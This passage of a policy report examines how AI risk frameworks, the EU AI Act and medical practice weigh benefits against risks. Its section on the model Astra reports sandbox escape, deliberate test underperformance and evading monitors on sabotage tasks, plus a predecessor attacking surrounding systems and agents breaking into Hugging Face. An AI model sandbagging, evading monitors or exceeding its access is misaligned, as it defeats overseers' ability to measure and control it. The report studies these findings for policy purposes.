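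Numbers may also give a false impression of objectivity. A tool can be fair on one measure and unfair on another, as Chouldechova showed for predictions of reoffending, so a provider could choose the measure that makes its product look best. Supporters of the two-step test accept that no calculation can settle such questions. They want providers to use several measures for each kind of risk and to explain in writing which trade-offs they made and why.

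### An opaque device that is more accurate

The different readings of Article 9 can be tested on an opaque medical device, one whose workings nobody can follow. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients with cancer, it finds 950 cases and a transparent device finds 920, with equally few false alarms. Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models would not apply, because the transparent model is less accurate.

Medical-device law can treat opacity as a risk and weigh it against the benefit to patients. Suppose an opaque tool misses 50 of 1,000 cancers and a transparent one misses 80. Switching to the transparent tool would leave 30 more cancers undetected, which could worsen the benefit-risk ratio, and the manufacturer would then not have to switch. But the comparison should count the cancers doctors find when working with each tool. If doctors could follow the transparent tool's reasoning and catch 40 of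 the 80 cancers it missed, they would find 960. If they caught only five of the 50 that the opaque tool missed, they would find 955, and the transparent tool would be better. A manufacturer would have to test this, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from explanations.

Under the AI Act, the provider could defend the opaque tool by comparing harms alone. Article 9 covers harms to health, and if doctors rely on the tool, a cancer it misses is such a harm. Switching to the transparent tool would reduce the risk from opacity but increase the risk of missed cancers. The strictest reading of the Act overlooks that second risk and would require the transparent tool whatever the tests showed, because opacity is a risk and a feasible design would remove it. The reasonableness standard and the two-step test would also support the opaque tool, but by counting the 30 lost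 diagnoses as lost usefulness.

The dispute matters more when the benefit is something other than preventing harm that the tool itself would cause. Suppose doctors read every scan themselves and use the tool only as a second check. If the doctor and the tool both miss a cancer, that is less clearly a harm done by the tool and more like a benefit it failed to provide. A provider that could count only harms would find it harder to defend the opaque tool, even though patients would be better off with it.

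The readings also treat cost savings differently. If the two tools were equally accurate but the opaque one cost half as much, the two-step test would count the saving and might allow the opaque tool. The strict reading would not, and medical-device law would not count the saving as a benefit to patients.

Article 9 alone cannot settle the case, because Article 13 separately requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 13 does not expressly require a model whose inner workings people can read. A provider might argue that its opaque tool complies because it marks the suspicious area on each scan and comes with error rates for different groups of patients. Unless the Commission first limits Article 13 for medical devices, regulators and courts will have to decide whether that is enough.

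## How do developers of the most capable models count benefits?

Under its safety policy, Anthropic considers whether a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI and Google mainly judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, although Google lets benefits justify publishing a model for anyone to download. All three also take into account what competitors have released, so a careless competitor can lead a careful company to accept more risk.

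The companies set out these rules in published frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" means the most capable models). Each framework lists which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, which safeguards each capability requires, and when the developer will hold a model back. The harms they cover are far larger than those in most product law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

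The rules start from capabilities because what a model can do is easier to test than how much harm will follow. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI's staff then list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and measure how well they work. An internal advisory group recommends whether to release the model, and the company's leaders decide, so reaching the threshold doesn't rule out release.

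### Can benefits justify a release?

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must compare the risks of its models with their benefits to the world. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, mentions benefits in a much narrower context.

| Developer | Test for release | Role of benefits |
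|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company explains whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | Part of every Risk Report |
| Google | Safeguards bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level" | Weaker security is allowed if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks" |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Not among the listed grounds for the decision |

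Anthropic sets no formula for weighing benefits against risks and no upper limit on the risk that benefits could justify. When it relies partly on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, it counts its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy among the benefits. That benefit may be real, but it is hard to measure and could support almost any release that keeps the company competitive.

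Google's exception applies to models whose weights it has published. Google normally protects weights from theft, but this makes no sense once they are public, so it compares the model's benefits and risks instead. Google also says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", which could let benefits influence what it calls acceptable. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

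OpenAI's advisory group considers the model's capability, the possible harms, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. Read literally, the test is the same for a model that could speed up cancer research as for one that writes better advertisements. But people must judge what "sufficiently" means, as they must with "acceptable" in the EU AI Act, and they may consider the benefits when they do.

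Meta has changed its wording on what happens when safeguards fail. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. It would also take the measures listed in a table. In the matching sentence of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in 2026, Meta promises only the measures in the table. Like OpenAI's test, Meta's conclusion about a particular model concerned only risk. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release".

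### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this stricter policy with one that separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). It no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

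Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. If one company paused and the others went on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

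One objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, because a company is then most tempted to continue. A promise with an exception for that case also gives rivals less reason to make their own. People discussing the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether such promises had ever been unconditional. One commenter thought it would be strange if a promise to delay "if needed" had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". But people in the discussion also acknowledged that early advocates had written about escape clauses and had expected the commitments to work largely by shaping regulation.

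OpenAI's behaviour that summer is some evidence on whether one company can slow down alone. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and reported great cost and delay. A leading developer can evidently withstand a delay of several weeks, but Anthropic's argument is about much longer pauses, during which a competitor could take the lead.

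Anthropic still makes two promises that depend on its competitors, both about models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when one close rival has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, but it has not committed to do so in this one.

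### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already available. If $R_0$ is the probability of a catastrophe without the release and $R_1$ the probability with it, the marginal risk is

$$R_1-R_0.$$

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack this year is 1%, and a company's new model would raise it to 3%, an increase of two percentage points. Now suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the chance is already 3%, and the company's model would raise it only to 3.2%. A company that accepts up to half a percentage point of added risk would withhold its model in the first case but release it in the second, where the risk is already higher.

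There is a good argument for this, because once attackers can use the rival's model, withholding a similar one prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. However, small additions accumulate. If ten companies each add 0.2 points, together they add as much risk as the release the company would have refused, and none of them has exceeded its limit.

Expectations can have the same effect before anyone has released a model. Suppose two companies are about to finish equally dangerous models, and each assumes the other will release. Each then concludes that releasing its own model would add little risk, so both release, although the risk would have stayed at 1% if both had held back.

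The three companies guard against these problems to different degrees. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a comparable system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it. A less conspicuous problem is that OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models in every ordinary release decision, where the framework doesn't impose these conditions.

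When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. For example, it says its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models have few safeguards. Anthropic refers to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, and those systems could include models that rivals have yet to release. But it promises to acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk from other systems, is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must join the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy in approving the Risk Report.

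A company that counts only its marginal risk should also count only its marginal benefit. If a rival's model already lets software companies find 900 dangerous flaws a year, and a new model would raise that to 950, the new model's marginal benefit is finding 50 more flaws. Counting all 950 as its benefit but only 0.2 points of added risk would bias the comparison towards release.

### Should a threshold allow for benefits?

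Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set a limit on risk itself. A risk threshold might rule out a model that raises the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

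Whoever sets a risk threshold has to decide whether to allow for benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino made the case for doing so with their speed-limit example, arguing that if a limit on AI risk ignored what AI is for, there would be no obvious place to set it above zero. The case against is that the gains from a future model are speculative and go largely to its developer and customers, while a catastrophe could hurt people who never used it.

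One advantage of allowing for benefits when setting the threshold, rather than weighing them at each release, is that the decision comes before anyone has a finished model to sell. A company then can't use a promising product as a reason to exceed the limit. The disadvantage is that the limit may block an unusually valuable model that exceeds it only slightly. Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Having governments set them would at least take the decision away from the companies that profit from a release.

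### The EU's code of practice

Developers can voluntarily follow Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for the most capable general models. Under the code, they should set their own criteria for accepting each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from such models, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI divides each kind of risk into tiers according to what a model can do, adds a safety margin, and considers how likely and how large the remaining harm is. For example, it has treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because it could not rule that out. It then records why the risk is acceptable and what could make that justification fail. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy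 the model until further safeguards reduce the risk. Its account of this decision does not include benefits to users as a factor.

The legal framework also covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It covers harmful manipulation too, which OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, so developers are required to judge that risk acceptable before there is a settled way to measure it.

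### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

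When a developer can restrict access to a model, it has to decide who should have the model first rather than whether to release it. Suppose that giving a model to 100 software companies provides 60% of the defensive benefit of a full release and 5% of the risk. Releasing it to everyone would then add only 40% of the benefit but 95% of the risk. The developer can't use the benefit from the first 100 companies to justify the wider release. Safeguards can reduce the added risk, though they also take some capability away from legitimate users.

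The public evidence was stronger for the risk than for the benefit. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The clearest improvement was therefore in the skill more useful to attackers, since defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws. Defenders do use exploits to show which flaws are urgent, and an early start helps them even if the model finds few flaws that other tools would miss. A better test of the benefit would be to count the serious flaws that the selected organisations fixed before attackers could use them.

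### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision that September and published more of its evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

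OpenAI's framework called for it to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. In August, when it already suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, it described revising the framework as future work. It released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached that level, because it had concluded that the new safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

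Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate measures only one layer of protection, and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success and attempts were independent, which real ones are not, 20 attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one success.

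OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for catching bad behaviour. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected and sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

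OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Since Astra is also newer and more capable, that comparison doesn't measure how much usefulness its safeguards removed. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI published much less about benefits. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during one test, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. The company calls helping defenders a central part of its approach to safety, but in these two announcements it did not estimate how many attacks that help would prevent. Such an estimate could count even if risk is defined only as harm, because preventing an attack reduces harm. Counting a benefit such as faster scientific research would require a framework that, like Anthropic's,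 compares risks with benefits of every kind.

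## How can benefits and risks be weighed in one decision?

Weighing an AI system's benefits against its harms requires a rule for combining them, and reasonable rules can lead to very different decisions. In the invented example below, four rules lead to four different choices. Medical researchers have a formula that puts benefit and harm on one scale, and by that measure AI-supported breast screening in Sweden did better than ordinary screening. For effects that don't fit on any single scale, a developer can write out an argument and use a staged release to test the estimates behind it.

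### Four rules and four choices

Suppose a health service can buy one of three versions of an AI system that finds a deadly disease early, or do without one. Version C recommends treatment most readily. It therefore averts the most deaths, but it also causes the most, because the treatment kills some patients who did not need it. These are the expected numbers per 100,000 people:

| Option | Deaths averted | Deaths caused | Difference |
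|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 15 | 65 |

Each rule leads to a different choice:

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | No system | It causes no deaths |
| Maximise net benefit | C | It has the largest difference |
| Cap harm (here at 3 deaths), then maximise benefit | A | B and C exceed the cap |
| Reduce risk until the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate (here, more than 3 averted deaths given up for each death prevented) | B | Going from C to B gives up 20 averted deaths to prevent 10, a ratio of 2. Going from C to A gives up 40 to prevent 13, a ratio of 3.1 |

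Minimising harm rules out every version only because it ignores deaths from the disease. If 100 people in 100,000 would die of the disease without the system, total deaths would be 100 with no system, 62 with A, 45 with B and 35 with C. A service that minimised total deaths would therefore choose C. Someone who thinks that killing a patient is far worse than failing to save one would prefer the narrower rule.

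That view can also be part of a net-benefit calculation. If causing one death is as bad as failing to avert $w$ deaths, each option's score is

$$\text{deaths averted}-w\times\text{deaths caused}.$$

C scores highest when the weight $w$ is below 2, B when it is between 2 and about 6.7, A when it is between about 6.7 and 20, and having no system when it is above 20. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore still disagree about which version to buy if they use different weights, and the difference between their weights measures how much they disagree.

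A cap prevents a large benefit from justifying unlimited harm, and an outsider can easily check whether a system meets it. But it can rule out a much more beneficial system for slightly exceeding the limit. If a fourth version averted 200 deaths and caused four, a cap of three would still lead to choosing A, giving up 160 averted deaths to prevent two. A cap also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. If the best estimate for A is two deaths but the evidence is consistent with six, A meets the cap on the best estimate but not on a cautious one.

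### Gross disproportion

The fourth rule is the British "as low as reasonably practicable", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour for AI. It comes from a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to remove it, "in money, time or trouble". The owner could leave the road unsecured only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE now describes its 2001 guidelines for inspectors as historical, but the test comes from the courts.

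HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25-year life, HSE values the expected deaths and injuries at £9,283, which is the benefit of removing the risk. The company must accept costs somewhat larger than the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, it might have to spend up to ten times the benefit, or about £93,000. There is no fixed formula for this factor, but HSE's rules of thumb are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

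Applying this test to the medical system requires deciding whether the deaths that a safer version would no longer prevent count as a sacrifice. The table counts them, but HSE's checklist counts only costs to the company or other body responsible for the risk, not costs to the public. Suppose replacing C with A would cost the developer £2 million. At HSE's 2003 value of about £1.34 million for each death prevented, avoiding 13 deaths from the treatment is worth about £17 million. Under the checklist, the developer would therefore have to make the change, even though 40 more people would die of the disease.

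HSE's guidance also contains a principle that could support C. HSE says a safety measure should not go ahead if it moves risk from one group of people to another and the new risk is greater than the one it replaces. If the 20 deaths that B fails to avert count as a new risk, moving from C to B would be wrong, because it would prevent only 10 deaths. The result would therefore be A if lost benefit counts for nothing, B if it counts as a sacrifice, and C if it counts as a new risk.

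Counting lost benefits as a sacrifice is a reasonable compromise. It keeps the British rule's bias towards safety without ignoring patients the system would have saved. The two-step reading of the EU AI Act similarly treats lost usefulness as a drawback of a safeguard. The British rule doesn't require developers to count lost benefits this way, so a developer that does should say so.

The result also depends on which option is already in use, because HSE compares each option with the present situation. With a factor of 3.5, a service using C would have to switch to A, since the ratio of 3.1 is within the limit. But a service using B could keep it, because moving to A would give up 20 averted deaths to prevent three, a ratio of 6.7, which is above the limit.

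Britain combines this test with a cap. For sites that could have major industrial accidents, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* defines a level of risk as intolerable and requires companies to reduce it "almost irrespective of cost". Companies can use gross disproportion as a defence only below that level. Applied to AI, this combination would rule out extreme danger however useful the system, but would still allow its benefits to be weighed against smaller dangers.

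### Clinical net benefit

In the example, benefits and harms are both measured in deaths. More often they are different things, such as finding a cancer and performing an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, put them on one scale with an exchange rate, which they describe as a clinical judgement about how much each is worth.

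The exchange rate comes from asking how likely a cancer would have to be before a doctor, or an informed patient, would choose a biopsy. Call that probability $t$. Someone who would choose a biopsy at a 10% risk, but not below it, accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. Each unnecessary biopsy is then one-ninth as bad as finding a cancer is good, or in general $t/(1-t)$. If a test flags some of $n$ people, its net benefit is

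$$\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $TP$ is the number of people it flags correctly (true positives) and $FP$ the number it flags wrongly (false positives).

Suppose a test correctly flags 80 people in 1,000 and wrongly flags 200. At $t=10\%$, its net benefit is $0.08-0.2/9$, or about 0.058. That is as good as finding 58 cancers per 1,000 people with no false alarms. If 100 of the 1,000 have cancer, biopsying everyone would have a net benefit of $0.1-0.9/9=0$, the same as biopsying nobody, so using the test is better than either.

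For someone who would accept a biopsy only if their risk were at least 30%, the same test has a net benefit of about −0.006, which is worse than testing nobody. Researchers often plot net benefit over a range of values of $t$ so that readers with different priorities can draw their own conclusions. But Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, report that these plots are widely misunderstood.

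### AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each scan. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

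Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They report the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. They also report that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in each group, leaving about 15 false alarms per 1,000 of these women. The detection rates in the table come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

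| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | about 15 | about 15 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Net benefit at $t=10\%$ | 4.7 | 3.3 |

The AI group's advantage of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 is the same for any value of $t$, because the two groups had about the same number of false alarms. A small difference hidden by rounding would hardly matter, because even ten extra false alarms per 1,000 would leave the AI group slightly ahead at $t=10\%$. Ordinary screening was not on the trade-off frontier, so the health service could find more cancers without accepting more false alarms.

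The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. There were 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result met that standard but did not establish a reduction.

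The net-benefit figure may also overstate what patients gained. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together came to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light only after the two-year follow-up, or never. The formula counts each as a full benefit, but finding a cancer early can save a woman's life if it would have grown, and leads to unnecessary treatment if it would never have harmed her.

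The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible. Gommers and colleagues also found that AI improved detection of invasive cancers but not of those confined to where they began, which are less likely to become dangerous. Results from later screening rounds, and eventually data on deaths, would be better evidence.

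Choosing $t$ matters more when a system finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist to read each scan. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with the radiologist's 95.2%, so it raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000. On these figures, the AI has the higher net benefit if $t$ is below about 17%, and the radiologist does if $t$ is higher. However, the figures compare single readings, not final decisions to call women back.

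### Assurance cases that include benefit

Net benefit works when only a few effects matter and they can be measured. But a self-driving taxi service might save lives, invade privacy, clean the air and put drivers out of work, and there is no accepted way to convert all of these into a common unit. One alternative is an assurance case, which uses evidence and structured argument to show that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Safety engineers have long written assurance cases for aircraft and oil platforms. They break a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

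Most assurance cases argue only that a system is safe enough. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, offer a template that includes benefit, and illustrate it with an imaginary taxi service. The main claim is that using the system for a stated purpose, in a stated place, will be ethically acceptable. They define this as meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. Three branches of the argument collect the evidence:

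- **Benefit.** The developer lists who gains and how. For each benefit, it shows what kind it is, how likely it is, how much it matters to the people who receive it, and how someone will check that it lasts. Pedestrians might gain cleaner air, which the city would have to go on measuring.
- **Harm.** The developer does the same for each hazard, with severity in place of importance, and shows that it will keep the hazard under control. Hazards include stress, loss of privacy and loss of work as well as injury.
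- **Autonomy.** The developer shows that the system does not manipulate or deceive people, that it responds to considerations they would endorse, that they can consent or opt out, and that someone can stop it. A passenger alone at night, for example, might not want the taxi to pick up a group of drunk strangers.

Each branch produces a table of effects on each group, and a further part of the argument, on transparency, gives others the information they need to check the claims. An argument about justice then uses the tables to support the main claim directly. First, no group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must receive compensation. If the taxis endanger pedestrians without helping them, the developer has to change the service or give it up. Next, the system must not entrench existing inequalities, for example by being unusable for disabled passengers.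 Finally, specialists and the people affected discuss the remaining benefits and risks, and adjust the plan until everyone can accept it without an unpalatable compromise.

Unlike all four decision rules, this doesn't maximise or minimise any total. A taxi service that saved many lives overall could still fail this test if one group bore only risk. The template also calls for evidence of both benefit and harm. Porter and colleagues quote the risk philosopher Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

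The template leaves many of the difficult judgements to its users. Porter and colleagues say that how to measure non-financial benefits and non-physical harms remains an open question, and they had not yet tried the template on a real system. They also leave open whether the list of affected people should include, for instance, future generations or the miners who dig up the raw materials. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same taxi service, although a reader could see where they disagreed.

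*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts this kind of ethical argument into a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it considers safety together with issues such as privacy and fairness. It is integrated because it connects the ethical claim at the top to claims about the whole system in its surroundings, and those to claims about the AI model inside it. It is grounded because it relies on established safety practice, such as asking for stronger evidence where the risk is greater. For the taxi service, the claim that pedestrians will be safer would depend on how the car behaves in city traffic, which would depend on how reliably its model recognises a person in the dark. If tests contradicted the claim about the model, a reviewer could trace which ethical claims no longer had support.

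An assurance case can also become paperwork to defend a decision someone has already made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses safety cases for the most capable AI models, cites Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Adding benefits to an assurance case gives an optimistic developer more claims to exaggerate, so an independent reviewer needs to challenge the claims about benefits as hard as those about safety.

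### Staged use and Utah's prescribing pilot

All these methods depend on estimates, which are least reliable before anyone has used the system. One response is staged use, which means starting with few people or close supervision and expanding only if the results are good.

Testing a system before release can avert many deaths. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new system averts 38 more deaths than it causes per 100,000 people, and a 20% chance that it causes 100 more than it averts. Releasing it to everyone would avert a net 10 or so deaths per 100,000 on average. If a small trial could show which kind of system it is, and the health service released only the good kind, the average would rise to about 30. The trial would therefore avert about 20 more deaths per 100,000, minus whatever people lose by waiting.

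An early stage need not affect patients. After testing Google's mammography system on past scans, researchers ran it at 12 British sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it influence care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the score at which the system flags a scan. If the hospitals had relied on the original setting, it would have affected patients' care before anyone found the problem.

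Since October 2026, Utah has been piloting an AI system from the company Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, then reviews prescriptions after they take effect until the 500th patient, and from then on checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

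The stages gradually trade protection for convenience. At first, a mistake reaches a patient only if the physician misses it. Later, mistakes can reach patients directly, but by then the company and the state have some idea how common they are. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 100, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such error among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance among the first 500 would be only 5%.

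A pilot of this size therefore works better for acne creams, whose likely harms are mostly mild, than for treatments that occasionally kill. Even version C of the medical system would probably cause no deaths among 500 people, so the pilot couldn't distinguish it from A. Detecting rare deaths requires many more patients or monitoring that continues long after the early stages.

The reviews are also of little use unless they are independent. A physician who has approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may check the next one less carefully, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did with an AI product they had come to trust. One remedy would be to have some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

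The state's contract provides some outside checks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company relief from certain rules for 12 months and requires it to monitor and minimise risks. The company may share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors so that they can validate the results. It can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output, so it has a financial reason to find mistakes early. The agreement also states that Utah isn't endorsing the technology.

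Physician review mainly measures errors, so it can't establish how much patients benefit. The service costs from $4.99 a month, and it may mainly benefit people who would otherwise have gone without treatment. To measure that benefit, the state would have to compare the skin of patients who used the service with that of similar people who didn't, and find out how many of the service's patients would have seen a doctor anyway.

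## Should risk frameworks pursue benefits?

There is a good case for counting benefits in risk management, because people can also die for lack of a useful system. But it doesn't follow that the people who limit an AI system's risks should also promote its use. The US once had one agency both regulate and promote nuclear power, and another do the same for aviation. Congress later removed promotion from the regulator's job in both industries, with mixed results.

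### Three positions

Suppose a group of ten hospitals uses an AI tool to detect strokes at one of its hospitals. The tool saves 20 lives a year there, and its errors cause one death.

Someone who thinks benefits are irrelevant to risk management would look only at the one death and ask how to prevent it. Someone who thinks benefits can justify a residual risk would also consider the 20 lives, and might accept the risk if no reasonable safeguard could remove it. EU medical-device law works this way. Someone who thinks risk managers should maximise benefits would also ask why the other nine hospitals don't have the tool, since it could save a net 171 lives a year there. NIST's phrase about maximising positive impacts suggests this view.

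Someone in the hospital group should ask about the other nine hospitals, but people disagree about whether that should be the person who can switch the tool off. Showing that benefits matter justifies counting them, but giving risk managers the job of increasing them requires a further argument about who would do that job well.

### Harm from underuse

The main argument for counting benefits is that using too little AI also harms people. In 2020 the European Parliament called underuse a "major threat". This harm is easy to miss. If the stroke tool makes a fatal mistake, the patient's family may find out and a newspaper may report it, but if a patient dies in a hospital without the tool, nobody may ever know it would have helped. Officials who answer only for visible harm therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

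The best-known attempt to measure harm from delay concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model from the research organisation RAND that compares road deaths with and without such cars. In simplified form, the number of lives saved in year $t$ is

$$L_t=D_t\,m_t\,s_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the number of people who would die on the roads without self-driving cars, $m_t$ is the share of miles that self-driving cars drive, and $s_t$ is how much safer they are than human drivers. If 40,000 people would otherwise die, cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of the miles save 400 lives. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800.

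RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two policies for the US:

| | Introduce early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
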